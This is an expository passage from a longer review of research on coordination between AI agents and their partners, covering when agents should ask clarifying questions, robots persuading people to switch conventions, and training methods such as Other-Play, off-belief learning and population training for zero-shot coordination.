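A narrower question is worth less but may be easier to answer. If the robot asks "Do they go in the rack?" and the cook says no, the drawer becomes the best guess, with a probability of 0.75. The robot then earns 8 on average, so the expected reward with this question is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, and the question is worth 2.4. The open question is better only if asking it reduces the reward by less than 0.8 more than asking the narrower one does. Asking "Do they go in the tray?" is worth 0.8. A question is worth nothing if the robot would choose the rack whatever the answer.

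The robot also has to understand the answer. If it misunderstands 20% of the time and then chooses a wrong place, the value of the open question falls by half, to 1.6. If it misunderstands 40% of the time, asking it is no better than guessing.

Asking is also worth more when the robot would not otherwise learn where the knives go. If it would see the cook move misplaced knives, it would learn the right place after one mistake, so asking prevents only that mistake. If it would never see the correction, the answer is worth 3.2 every day.

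Santarra and Jhala (2016), in *Communicating Intentions for Coordination with Unknown Teammates*, use the same calculation to decide when an agent should ask what its teammate intends to do. For each possible answer, the agent calculates how much better its new plan would be than its old one. It then multiplies each improvement by the probability of that answer and adds the results. In the kitchen, "rack" changes nothing, while "drawer" and "tray" each improve the result by 8, so the total is again 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.2.

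In one experiment, an agent and a teammate chased several prey through a maze and had to trap one of them. The agent started with no idea what the teammate would do and learned by counting the teammate's actions. It asked fewer questions over time when the teammate behaved identically in every trial. The decline was weaker with a teammate that picked a random target each time, and not statistically significant with one that sometimes acted at random. The agent asked mostly near the start and at forks in the maze, where the teammate's choice made the most difference.

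*Adapting Plans through Communication with Unknown Teammates* (Santarra, 2016) gives a reason for asking early. An agent that only watches must wait until its teammate acts, which may be too late if the pair gets just one attempt. Santarra also points out that two answers can be useful together even when neither is useful alone, so an agent that evaluates questions one at a time may overlook both questions.

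But asking too early can also be wasteful. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) studies a robot that has to bring a tool to a worker without knowing which workstation the worker is walking to. The robot can ask whether the worker's destination is one of a list of stations, but then both of them lose a turn. If two stations need tools from the same toolbox, the robot can go to the toolbox first, and by the time it arrives the worker's path may have revealed the destination.

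Their robot therefore considers asking only when it can't yet tell two destinations apart and would have to act differently for each. It estimates how long the uncertainty will last by calculating the expected number of steps until the worker does something that fits only one destination. In one example, the worker could take four steps without revealing the destination, but on average reveals it by the second or third.

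Macke and colleagues ran 100 simulations with 50 workstations and five toolboxes. When listing more stations in a question carried no extra penalty, their method did about as well as simpler rules for asking. It clearly outperformed them as the penalty for each extra station grew. It also asked 23% fewer questions when that penalty rose from 0 to half a step per station.

The simulated worker always understood the question, answered truthfully and took a shortest route, but a person may not. The burden of asking a person is also harder to define than a lost turn. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) separates the delay to the task, the effort of searching for the information without help, the interruption of notifying the person, and the time the person takes to answer. If the agent finds the information while waiting, it can withdraw the question, so the person is interrupted but does not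 have to answer.

### Giving a command or claiming to know best

A robot can use speech to get a person to switch to a better convention. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) compared two kinds of robot speech with the use of actions alone. In the task, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room, with HERB facing either the door or into the room. Facing the door is better because HERB's sensors can then detect the exit, but an inexperienced person may not realise this.

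The bounded-memory adaptation model already included a person's adaptability, and the researchers added compliance, the chance that the person switches after a spoken command. The robot estimates the two separately because someone who resists a tug on the table may still respond to a request. In data the researchers collected beforehand, most people followed a command immediately, but they were generally less ready to switch when the robot only turned the table the other way.

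In the robot's calculations, facing the door had a value of 20 and facing the room had a value of 15, and each turn of delay reduced the value by 10%. Facing the door is still worth 16.2 after two lost turns, but after three it is worth 14.6, less than giving in at once. The robot can therefore spend one turn disagreeing and one giving a spoken command and still do better than if it had given in immediately, but it should not hold out longer.

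The experiment took place online, with 151 people who chose which way to rotate the table and watched videos of the result. To tempt them towards the worse option, the researchers told them that the table was already turned slightly that way. If the person and the robot chose opposite directions, the table didn't move. There were three versions of the robot:

- One could only act, by trying to rotate the table its own way.
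- One could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise".
- One could also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task".

With the robot that only acted, 60% of people switched to the better way. Everyone switched with the robot that could give commands, a significantly higher share than with either of the other robots. With the robot that made the statement of confidence, 79% switched, which was not significantly different from 60%.

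The result for commands includes some people who switched before the robot had said anything. The robot started by acting, and these people switched after a single disagreement. The command was for those who resisted.

The statement of confidence failed partly because people doubted it. One participant wrote that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether the robot was programmed to oppose them. The researchers suspected that "I think" sounded hesitant, so they ran a follow-up with 52 people in which the robot said "I know the best way of doing the task". 90% switched, again not significantly more than 79%, and people still doubted the robot.

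Nikolaidis and colleagues describe the statement as telling people why the robot acts as it does, but it gives no reason that anyone could check. They contrast it with the messages drivers preferred in earlier research on cars, such as "There is an obstacle ahead", which a driver can check by looking up. They suggest having HERB explain that its camera couldn't see the door, which might have worked better. The statement also doesn't tell the person which way to turn the table, whereas the command does.

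Trust ratings were statistically equivalent for the robot that gave commands and the one that only acted. The researchers could not show equivalence for the robot that claimed to know best, and they interpret this as a loss of trust. Failing to show equivalence is weak evidence of a difference, though the participants' comments suggest some distrust.

As in the joystick experiment, many people would probably have followed a mistaken robot too.

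### When language models ask

A language model can ask about almost anything in plain words, including which convention a person follows. Most research on language models' questions concerns requests with missing or ambiguous details, which is a broader problem than uncertainty about conventions. But the details people leave out often include preferences that a regular colleague would already know, such as the format of a report.

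Models often answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to answer, none asked for clarification in more than about 5% of ambiguous cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

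The gap between recognising and asking is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements may reflect a general tendency to answer "ambiguous". The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are also old by late 2026. However, research on other models has found similar problems. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that ten models in one benchmark asked too little, especially later in a conversation, and that agents in another tended to invent missing details when using software tools.

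*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in three agents that search the web and write long reports. The team first looked at how three junior researchers reworded their requests after seeing an answer. In 176 cases the final request contained something the first had left out. Of these, 45% added limits such as a time or place, 37% added precise terminology and 33% added preferences about the answer. The team then removed such details from existing test questions.

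The agents usually didn't notice that anything was missing. When they did, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports met the original need less well, especially when the limits or the terminology were missing, but the citations supported the claims about as often as before. A user could therefore receive a well-sourced report that doesn't answer the question they meant to ask.

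In three of four comparisons, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed no gap in the request. This doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may notice mainly the gaps that are hardest to fill by guessing. The instructions never mentioned that a request might be incomplete, so the agents may have had little reason to think a question would be welcome.

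Agents in everyday use do ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the stops it made on its own initiative, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

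Training can make models better at deciding when to ask. An agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95% of all cases, vague and clear. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about programming tasks, favouring relevant questions that a user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's score of 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

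How much an answer helps depends on what the agent doesn't know. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is underspecified. The gain was 17.4 points larger when part of the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, perhaps because an agent can sometimes guess what an ambiguous phrase means. Clarification did much less to stop agents from breaking constraints on how to do the task. Many conventions are such constraints, so asking about the goal may not be enough.

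In a building task described in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), human builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording. One builder, told to do "the same thing" on the other side, started without asking and only later discovered how much had to be mirrored. A language model given the same instruction asked what the instruction meant. Starting straight away is often sensible when mistakes are easy to undo, but a question might have saved this builder some work.

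### What questions cost the user

Some questions are much harder to answer than others, so the number of questions is a poor measure of the burden on the user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) instead gives each question 1 point, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. Another language model assigns the scores. A clear and necessary question might score 1.2, compared with 2.3 for a muddled request for something the agent could have looked up.

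To check this measure, the researchers showed people pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions and asked which conversation took more effort. Leaving out ties, people's answers matched the measure 75% of the time.

They then tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Limiting them to one to three questions reduced the burden on the user by 36% to 73%, while the models kept 86% to 94% of their reward. Some of that reward came from tasks the models could have completed without asking, so the limit may have removed a larger share of the reward that came from asking questions.

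Whether such a limit is worthwhile depends on how much users value their attention. In one illustration, Zhang and colleagues treat each unit of cost as equal to 3 points of reward out of 100. At that rate, the clear question above is worth asking only if it raises the expected reward by more than 3.6 points, and the muddled one only if the increase is more than 6.9 points.

Models differed greatly in how well they asked questions. For each unit of cost, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 both gained over double the reward of the next best model. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained. Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents a record of the user's earlier answers and had them check each new question against it, which reduced the cost by a further 13% with little loss of reward. Checking questions without the record lowered the reward and produced less useful questions for the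 same cost.

The record lasted for only one session. An agent that works with the same person for months could save their answers about lasting conventions so that it doesn't have to ask again for each task, as long as it notices when the person's habits change.

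## Safe policies that need no shared convention

If a partner can't answer a question in time and a probe is too risky, the agent needs a safe default. In a corridor, it can stop against the wall. A card game like Hanabi is too complicated for a designer to write such a policy by hand, so researchers have looked for training methods that produce one.

### Relabelling the partner

In Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, an agent trains with a copy of itself, as in self-play, but in each training episode the copy's version of the game has different labels. The relabelling must be a symmetry of the game, which means it can rename situations, observations and actions, but the same moves must still lead to the same results and rewards.

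Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

where φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after relabelling.

In the lever game, swapping any of the nine levers worth 1 leaves the game unchanged. If the agent learns to pull the third lever, its relabelled copy is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so they earn 1/9 (about 0.11) on average. No other lever is worth 0.9, so relabelling never moves the tenth lever, and two players who both choose it always match and earn 0.9. If each player pulls the tenth lever with probability x and otherwise one of the nine, the average reward is 0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9, which is highest at x = 1.

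The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each player during training, as part of a method called Other-Play. This raised the average cross-play score, earned by pairing agents from separate training runs, from 2.52 to 15.32 out of 25, while self-play scores stayed near 24. For agents that also had to predict which cards were playable, the method raised the cross-play score from 17.65 to 22.07. In a small test, 20 board-game players averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

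Shuffling colours does not prevent every arbitrary convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that works however the colours are labelled. In later tests by Hu and colleagues, Other-Play agents used hints about a card's number to tell the partner to play it. They scored 22.81 with a partner that used the same convention but only 4.05 with one that used colour hints instead.

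Treutlein and colleagues found a problem with Other-Play that remains even when the designer knows every symmetry. Two players choose between two levers twice, gaining 1 for a match and losing 1 for a miss. In the first round they can only guess. After a match they face the problem that Goyal and Janssen raised, because Other-Play rates repeating and switching equally. The players average 0.5 if both follow the same plan and −0.5 if one repeats and the other switches. In the experiments, separate training runs produced each plan about equally often.

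Treutlein and colleagues break ties by training up to 32 policies, scoring each with a neural network that every designer sets up from the same random seed, and keeping the policy with the highest score. This works, but the shared seed is itself an arbitrary convention. They suggest that a common preference for simplicity could justify repeating it.

Other-Play also requires the designer to list the symmetries, which is easy for card colours but harder for a kitchen. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues relabelled the ingredients in OvercookedV2 and found that agents with a fixed view of the map still developed conventions about positions. With a view centred on each agent, Other-Play scored 116.8 in cross-play. An earlier study reported 47, but the two set-ups are not directly comparable.

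### Keeping choices random during training

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that needs no list of symmetries. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, from zero if it always does the same thing to a maximum if every action is equally likely. Many training methods add a small reward for entropy to keep the agent exploring, and Forkel and colleagues made this reward much larger.

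They illustrate the idea with a game in which both players receive the payoff shown.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained by self-play settle on either A or B, and they average 0 when paired with agents from separate runs. A large entropy reward keeps both players close to random during training. Against a partner who plays each action a third of the time, A and B each score 1/3 on average and C scores 1, so C becomes the most likely choice, while A and B remain equally likely. After training, the agent stops choosing at random and always plays its most likely action, C.

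Forkel and colleagues proved that, with a large enough entropy reward, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the game. The proof applies to an idealised form of training with exact, infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered the noisy steps of ordinary training, but they withdrew that part after finding a mistake.

In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight on entropy from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, above the previous record of 24.30. The self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48, so a designer who looked only at self-play would have had no reason to change the setting.

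The method fails when the safe default needs a reliable partner. In a version of Cat and Dog where removing the wall subtracts 3, Alice learns to remove it. If it subtracts 8, she learns to bail for 1, although removing the wall could still earn 2, because the entropy reward makes Bob too erratic. If Bob names the animal he sees with probability r and otherwise guesses wrong, removing the wall earns 20r − 18 on average, which beats bailing only when r is above 0.95. With the smaller penalty, r need only be above 0.7. Bailing would be right with a real partner who made that many mistakes, but Bob is erratic only because of the training. In Yokai, another cooperative game, an entropy reward large enough to make agents from separate training runs compatible also stopped them from learning to play well.

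### Reading past moves as if they were random

Suppose a Hanabi partner points out that a card is green. The card is certainly green. Under some conventions the hint also means "play this card", but a stranger may not follow them. Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning to keep the first meaning and discard the second. It works as follows:

1. The designer fixes a reference policy, usually one that acts at random.
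2. At each decision, the agent works out how likely each hidden state of the game is, assuming that all past moves came from the reference policy.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that everyone will follow the new policy from now on.
4. Training continues until the new policy stops changing.

In Cat and Dog, an Alice who acts at random turns on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing is worth 0 to him on average, so he bails for 0.5. If Alice removes the wall, he can see the animal whatever her reason, so he names it and earns 10. Alice expects Bob to act this way, which makes signalling worth 0.5 to her, bailing 1 and removing the wall 5, so she removes the wall.

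The different assumptions about past and future matter. If Alice also expected Bob's future moves to be random, she would bail.

Hu and colleagues proved that training has only one possible result for a given reference policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so separate training runs should agree. In Hanabi, agents trained this way scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. The best agents score about 24.5, so conventions seem to add less than four points to what players can score from the plain meaning of hints.

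Designers can recover some of those points by repeating the process with the new policy as the reference. The next agent assumes its partner shares useful facts and avoids bad moves. After four levels, the cross-play score was 23.76. The score with a human proxy was 16.76, compared with 13.56 after one level and 8.55 for Other-Play.

The guarantee of a single result covers only games in which players take turns, but two people in a corridor move at the same time. A designer can treat one as moving first and hide that move from the other. The choice of order may change the resulting policy, though, in which case separate designers would also have to agree on the order.

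Off-belief learning also discards conventions that the partners form during play. Suppose that in the first of ten rounds, Alice lights the bulb for a cat, Bob guesses "cat", and both see that he was right. An off-belief Bob still assumes that Alice lit the bulb at random, so he treats the match as a coincidence rather than as evidence of her code. He learns no more from the next lit bulb than he did from the first. Alice therefore removes the wall every time and they earn 50, whereas trying a code and correcting it after a miss would earn 90 on average. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people often adapt to each other within a game and that their method doesn't capture this.

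### Agreeing on something both can see

Some tasks have no safe default. If two players must pick the same one of five equivalent cards, no card stands out as the 0.9 lever does, so Other-Play can do no better than chance. Benintendi and colleagues gave agents a way to agree during the game, modelled on how people follow each other's gaze.

The MATE method adds two things to Other-Play. Each agent receives a map of its partner's visual attention one step earlier, translated into the agent's own labels. An extra training term rewards the agent for attending to relevant objects, especially those its partner will attend to next.

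In the card game, the players deliberate for seven steps, then each privately chooses a card. MATE agents gradually focused on the same card and matched 82% of the time in cross-play, compared with 20% by chance. All three parts were necessary. Without Other-Play, the agents matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance in cross-play. Without the partner's map or the term that tied attention to objects, they also stayed at chance.

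Other-Play alone could not do well in this game because its agents received no information about each other. The comparison therefore shows that such information can help, but it doesn't show that MATE finds better defaults. MATE also did best in a foraging game where two agents had to collect the same apple together. In OvercookedV2, it scored 132.2 in cross-play, against 125.3 for high entropy and 116.8 for ordinary Other-Play, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure that it was better.

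Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE only with AI partners, and training it requires software that detects the relevant objects. Because a person does not transmit an attention map, a robot would have to estimate one from the person's gaze, and the person would need some way to see what the robot was attending to.

### Language models in nine small games

Language models can play a new game from a description, without any training on it. Hayler and colleagues tested whether these models could also recognize when no convention exists. They used text agents, which choose each move during play, and code agents, which write a program for both players in advance. The researchers then paired one player's half of a code agent's program with the other player's half of another agent's program.

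Four of the nine games were Cat and Dog, its two ten-round versions and Brittle Bridge. In Narrow Tunnel, two players must swap ends of a tunnel that is partly too narrow for both. In Matrix Game, one player picks a row and the other a column, and they earn the number in that cell. In Permuted Levers, the players have ten rounds to choose the same lever out of five, which each player sees in a different order. In both versions of Tiny Hanabi, the first player can hint at a hidden card by choosing A, B or C.

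The agents received an explanation of cross-play and instructions to do well at it. Even so, the code agents' average score in Cat and Dog fell from 9.75 with their own programs to 2.41 with another program by the same model and −0.51 with programs by other models. They would have earned 5 by always removing the wall.

The text agents' reasoning shows what went wrong. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 found opposite codes natural. Gemini, as Alice, noted that neither code was better, then paired the lit bulb with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, read the lit bulb as a warning and concluded that it meant the dog. Some other models turned on the light for both animals, so they gave up the safe reward and Bob learned nothing from the light.

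A model with a stable idea of the natural code should at least be able to coordinate with itself. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw.

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that extra reasoning made the model more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist. They report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but the margins of error on its scores (1.20, −0.75 and 0.41) are too large to show a trend. Three newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned more.

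| Model playing Alice | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

Newer models were not reliably better, though. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, followed the safe policy almost perfectly, removing the wall as Alice and bailing as Bob when they saw only a signal.

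Rewording the game also changed the models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. When a red or blue light replaced the on/off light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed it less often. Qwen3-14B bailed more often with the new wording, and more often still when the description was in German. A model that understands why a policy is safe should follow it in any language, so even the models that played well in English may not have understood this.

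### When shared meanings help

Labels can also help strangers do better than the safe default. In the modified version of Tiny Hanabi, players earn 10 if their signalling conventions match, 0 if they don't, and 8 if the first player plays B, the safe action. The first player should therefore signal only if the chance of a match is above 80%. Two conventions are equally good, so Other-Play would choose B. But most code agents independently matched A with card 1 and C with card 2, following alphabetical and numerical order, and averaged 9.53 when paired with programs by other models.

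The same habit lowered scores in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the only code that always earns 10 is the reverse, A for card 2 and C for card 1. Agents from different models averaged 6.48 in that game. A similar conflict arose in a lever game that was not one of the main nine, where one lever had the highest payoff and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest payoff. Both levers stand out, so an agent has to guess which kind of focal point its partner will notice.

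Text agents did well at Hint-Guess, in which one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a card in the other's. If no card matches the target exactly, a similar one may work. If no card resembles the target, the hinter can show an unrelated card rather than one that matches a different card in the partner's hand. The partner can then rule out the card whose match the hinter didn't show. In nearly every case, the text agents gave the hints that people would expect, and they scored about as well as people do. Code agents did poorly because they fell back on alphabetical order or card positions.

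### Putting the principle in the prompt

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a coordination-friendly definition, a short set of general instructions for their agents. Under the version they wrote by hand, an agent must avoid any signalling convention that an equivalent one could replace, and any division of roles that the players could swap. With these instructions, every pairing of four text models scored exactly 5 in the game Cat and Dog. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games worked less reliably.

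The next table gives results across all nine games for text agents without and with the definition. Each model played with another instance of itself, so the results don't test play with strangers. A game counts as a failure if its score is at or below a set threshold. In the ten-round games, that threshold is just under 50, the score that always revealing earns.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures | Grok 4.1 Fast, average score | GPT-5.2, failures | GPT-5.2, average score |
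|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | −0.75 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 |
| Ten rounds | 4% → 0% | 95.80 → 50.00 | 16% → 0% | 82.71 → 50.00 |
| Ten rounds, hidden button rule | 8% → 4% | 82.01 → 49.64 | 14% → 2% | 76.95 → 49.91 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 7.38 → 8.22 | 10% → 18% | 8.92 → 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi, modified | 21% → 3% | 7.80 → 7.78 | 20% → 13% | 7.88 → 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | −149.69 → −15.86 | 10% → 10% | −13.00 → −13.72 |
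| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | −5.58 → −5.94 | 2% → 2% | −8.92 → −8.38 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 0.62 → 0.97 | 22% → 16% | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Permuted Levers | 2% → 2% | 6.08 → 6.28 | 2% → 2% | 7.24 → 6.88 |

The failure rate fell in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. But both models scored much lower on average in the two ten-round games, because they removed the wall every time instead of forming a code.

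In Brittle Bridge, Grok failed more often with the definition than without it, but the failures did far less damage. The players sometimes waited for each other until time ran out, whereas without the definition the bridge sometimes collapsed, which subtracts 1,000 from the score.

The definition helped code agents less. In Cat and Dog, it raised their average with other models' programs from −0.51 to 4.46. In the modified Tiny Hanabi, it lowered the average from 9.53 to 7.10 because some agents gave up the useful alphabetical code while others kept it. The new average was below the 8 available from B.

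Hayler and colleagues also had a language model improve the definition. Starting from several drafts, it proposed changes and kept versions that did well when code agents played Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. Under the resulting one-sentence definition, agents should prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might have, and avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Grok's text agents did better overall with this definition than with the hand-written one. Gains across other models were modest, and neither version helped text agents in a small form of Hanabi.

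### When staying safe is the bigger mistake

Hayler and colleagues would rather an agent stay with the safe default when a better convention could have been formed (under-coordination) than rely on a convention its partner does not share (over-coordination). They argue that over-coordination can fail catastrophically. This is a good reason to choose the safe default in a single round of Cat and Dog at even odds, and a stronger one when a bridge could collapse.

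In the ten-round games, by contrast, always revealing scored worse on average. Grok averaged 50 with the definition and 95.80 without it, even counting its failures. Always revealing would be the better policy for Grok only if each failed game did more than about 1,145 points of extra harm. For GPT-5.2, which failed more often, the threshold is about 204. These estimates are rough because each average comes from 50 games, and Grok failed in only two of them.

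Repetition helps only if the partners can recover from a miss. Code agents from different models averaged 25.49 in the same ten-round game and 36.23 with the definition, so they would have scored higher by always revealing. They had enough rounds to form a code, but their programs often didn't adjust to each other.

The hand-written definition could be changed to allow such recovery. Its test is whether an equivalent convention could replace the one in use, and one still could after nine successful rounds, even though the partner by then has good reason to expect the code. An instruction to avoid conventions that the partner has no reason to expect would rule out the first guess in a one-off game but allow a code that both players had seen work.

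Under-coordination can also be the bigger mistake for the player who receives a signal. In Cat and Dog, Bob needs much less confidence to act on a signal than Alice needs to send one, so an agent playing Bob should sometimes guess even if it would not have signaled as Alice. It may well face this choice with a human partner, because a person playing Alice won't have read the developers' definition and may signal anyway.

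A cautious policy isn't always safe. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo driverless cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating to let the other through. Yielding works well with a human driver who will take the gap, but if both cars keep yielding, neither gets through.

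## Training agents for unfamiliar partners

Methods like Other-Play discourage an agent from relying on arbitrary conventions. Another approach is to train the agent with partners that follow many different conventions, so that it learns to recognise and adopt a new partner's convention.

Researchers usually do this in two stages. They first train a varied population of partners and freeze them, so that they stop learning. Then they train the agent, drawing a partner at random for each episode. If P is the population and J(π, π′) is the expected reward when policies π and π′ play together, the agent looks for the policy π that maximises

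the average of J(π, π′) over all partners π′ in P.

This policy is the best response to the population. The agent doesn't know which partner it has drawn, so it needs a memory, usually a recurrent neural network. Suppose half the population keeps left in a corridor, half keeps right, and the agent meets the same partner ten times. If both always choose a side at the same moment, an agent without memory gets past the partner five times on average. An agent that remembers the first meeting gets past 9.5 times on average, because only the first meeting can go wrong.

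An agent with memory can adapt to its partner, but it may instead learn the kind of compromise that led Ni and colleagues to use specialists.

### Where the variety comes from

The best-known version of this approach is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seeds, which can lead agents to different conventions. To represent different levels of skill, they saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end.

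Training with the less skilled copies improved the agent's results considerably. In the original Overcooked tests, an agent trained with all the copies delivered 10.6 dishes per episode with a human proxy, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained only with the finished copies. With untrained partners, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0.

Fictitious Co-Play does not ensure that different random seeds lead to different conventions, so an easily discovered one can dominate the population. A half-trained network may also make different mistakes from a human beginner.

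Maximum-entropy population training adds a reward for spreading the population's choices over more situations and actions. This discourages the partners from all behaving alike, but it can vary their actions without giving them different conventions. In the corridor, choices are evenly spread when half the partners keep left and half keep right. They are also evenly spread when every partner tosses a coin, but then there is no convention for the agent to recognise.

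LIPO and CoMeDi, both from 2023, look for different conventions directly. As Sriraman and colleagues describe them, they aim for policies that are each optimal in self-play but incompatible with one another. Roughly, each policy maximises

J(π, π) − λ J(π, π′),

where π′ is another policy in the population and λ sets how strongly to penalise compatibility. Once one policy keeps left, another can do well by keeping right.

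But a policy can also lower its score with others by sabotage, for example by standing still whenever it detects an unfamiliar partner. CoMeDi includes extra training to discourage this. Both methods also leave out partners who are partly compatible with several conventions, as many people probably are.

GAMMA, from 2024, trains a generative model on examples of partners' behaviour. The model represents each style of play as a point in an abstract space, so new points produce new partners. These partners can fill gaps between the examples, but they are unlikely to play in a style far from all of them. A point between two conventions may also not be a convention itself. For example, a partner halfway between keeping left and keeping right would walk down the middle.

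TALENTS, a later method described in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), uses a similar space to help the agent adapt. It groups the points in that space into clusters, each representing one strategy, and trains the agent to respond to any of them. During play, an algorithm called fixed share tracks which strategy best fits the partner. It can update this estimate within an episode, so the agent can adjust if the partner switches strategies.

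### Making part of the task unattractive

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create variety by penalising partners for getting close to a chosen state of the game. In the simplest case, with one blocked state, a partner's reward at each step is

the ordinary reward − α / (d + ε),

where d is the distance from the blocked state, α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the blocked state is on the left of a corridor, the partner learns to keep right. The agent receives the ordinary reward and doesn't know what is blocked, so it has to cope with a partner who seems to avoid part of the room for no reason.

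A partner that avoids an essential state, such as the only stack of plates, can't serve anything, and practising with it teaches the agent little. The method therefore estimates how much blocking each state would reduce the expected reward, ΔV, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). β starts at 0, which makes every state equally likely to be chosen, and rises to 1 during training. When β is 1, a state whose blocking would reduce the reward by 3 is about 20 times less likely to be chosen than one whose blocking would make no difference.

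The table compares State-Blocked Coordination with the best of five or six other methods in each task. Cross-play here means inter-seed cross-play. In the first task, four agents start in the same place and have to reach four different destinations, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. The other tasks are Overcooked kitchens.

| Task | Best other method, cross-play | State-Blocked, cross-play | State-Blocked, self-play |
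|---|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 236 | 957 | 982 |
| Counter Circuit | 107 | 168 | 246 |
| Coordination Ring | 175 | 316 | 333 |
| Cramped Room | 227 | 256 | 257 |
| Forced Coordination | 140 | 160 | 193 |

Fictitious Co-Play, the oldest population method in the comparison, was the strongest competing method on every layout except Coordination Ring. The agent also needed practice with copies of itself, which made up half its training. On Counter Circuit, its cross-play score fell from 168 to 69 when it trained without the copies, and to 38 when it trained without the blocked partners.

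These margins may somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because Kang and colleagues tuned it separately for each task but followed the official implementations of rival methods. They also report that their method scored highest with 40 human participants. But in both games every player can see everything, so partners don't need to share information. State blocking produces partners who move differently, and it may be less useful where conventions concern what a signal means.

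### The population as a prior

The averaged objective weights each convention by its share of the training partners, so the trained agent acts as though new partners follow conventions in the same proportions. The training population therefore serves as the agent's prior over conventions, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

Suppose 24 of 32 training partners keep right and the agent meets each partner only once. Stopping against the wall scores 0.7, as before. Keeping right succeeds 75% of the time in training, so the agent learns to keep right. If it then moves to a building where half the people keep left, keeping right succeeds only 50% of the time, and stopping would be better.

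The problem is worse if none of the training partners keeps left. The agent then has no reason to learn what to do after a collision, and could go on indefinitely blocking a person who keeps left. It resembles a Bayesian agent that assigns zero probability to its partner's true type, although a neural network might still respond sensibly by luck.

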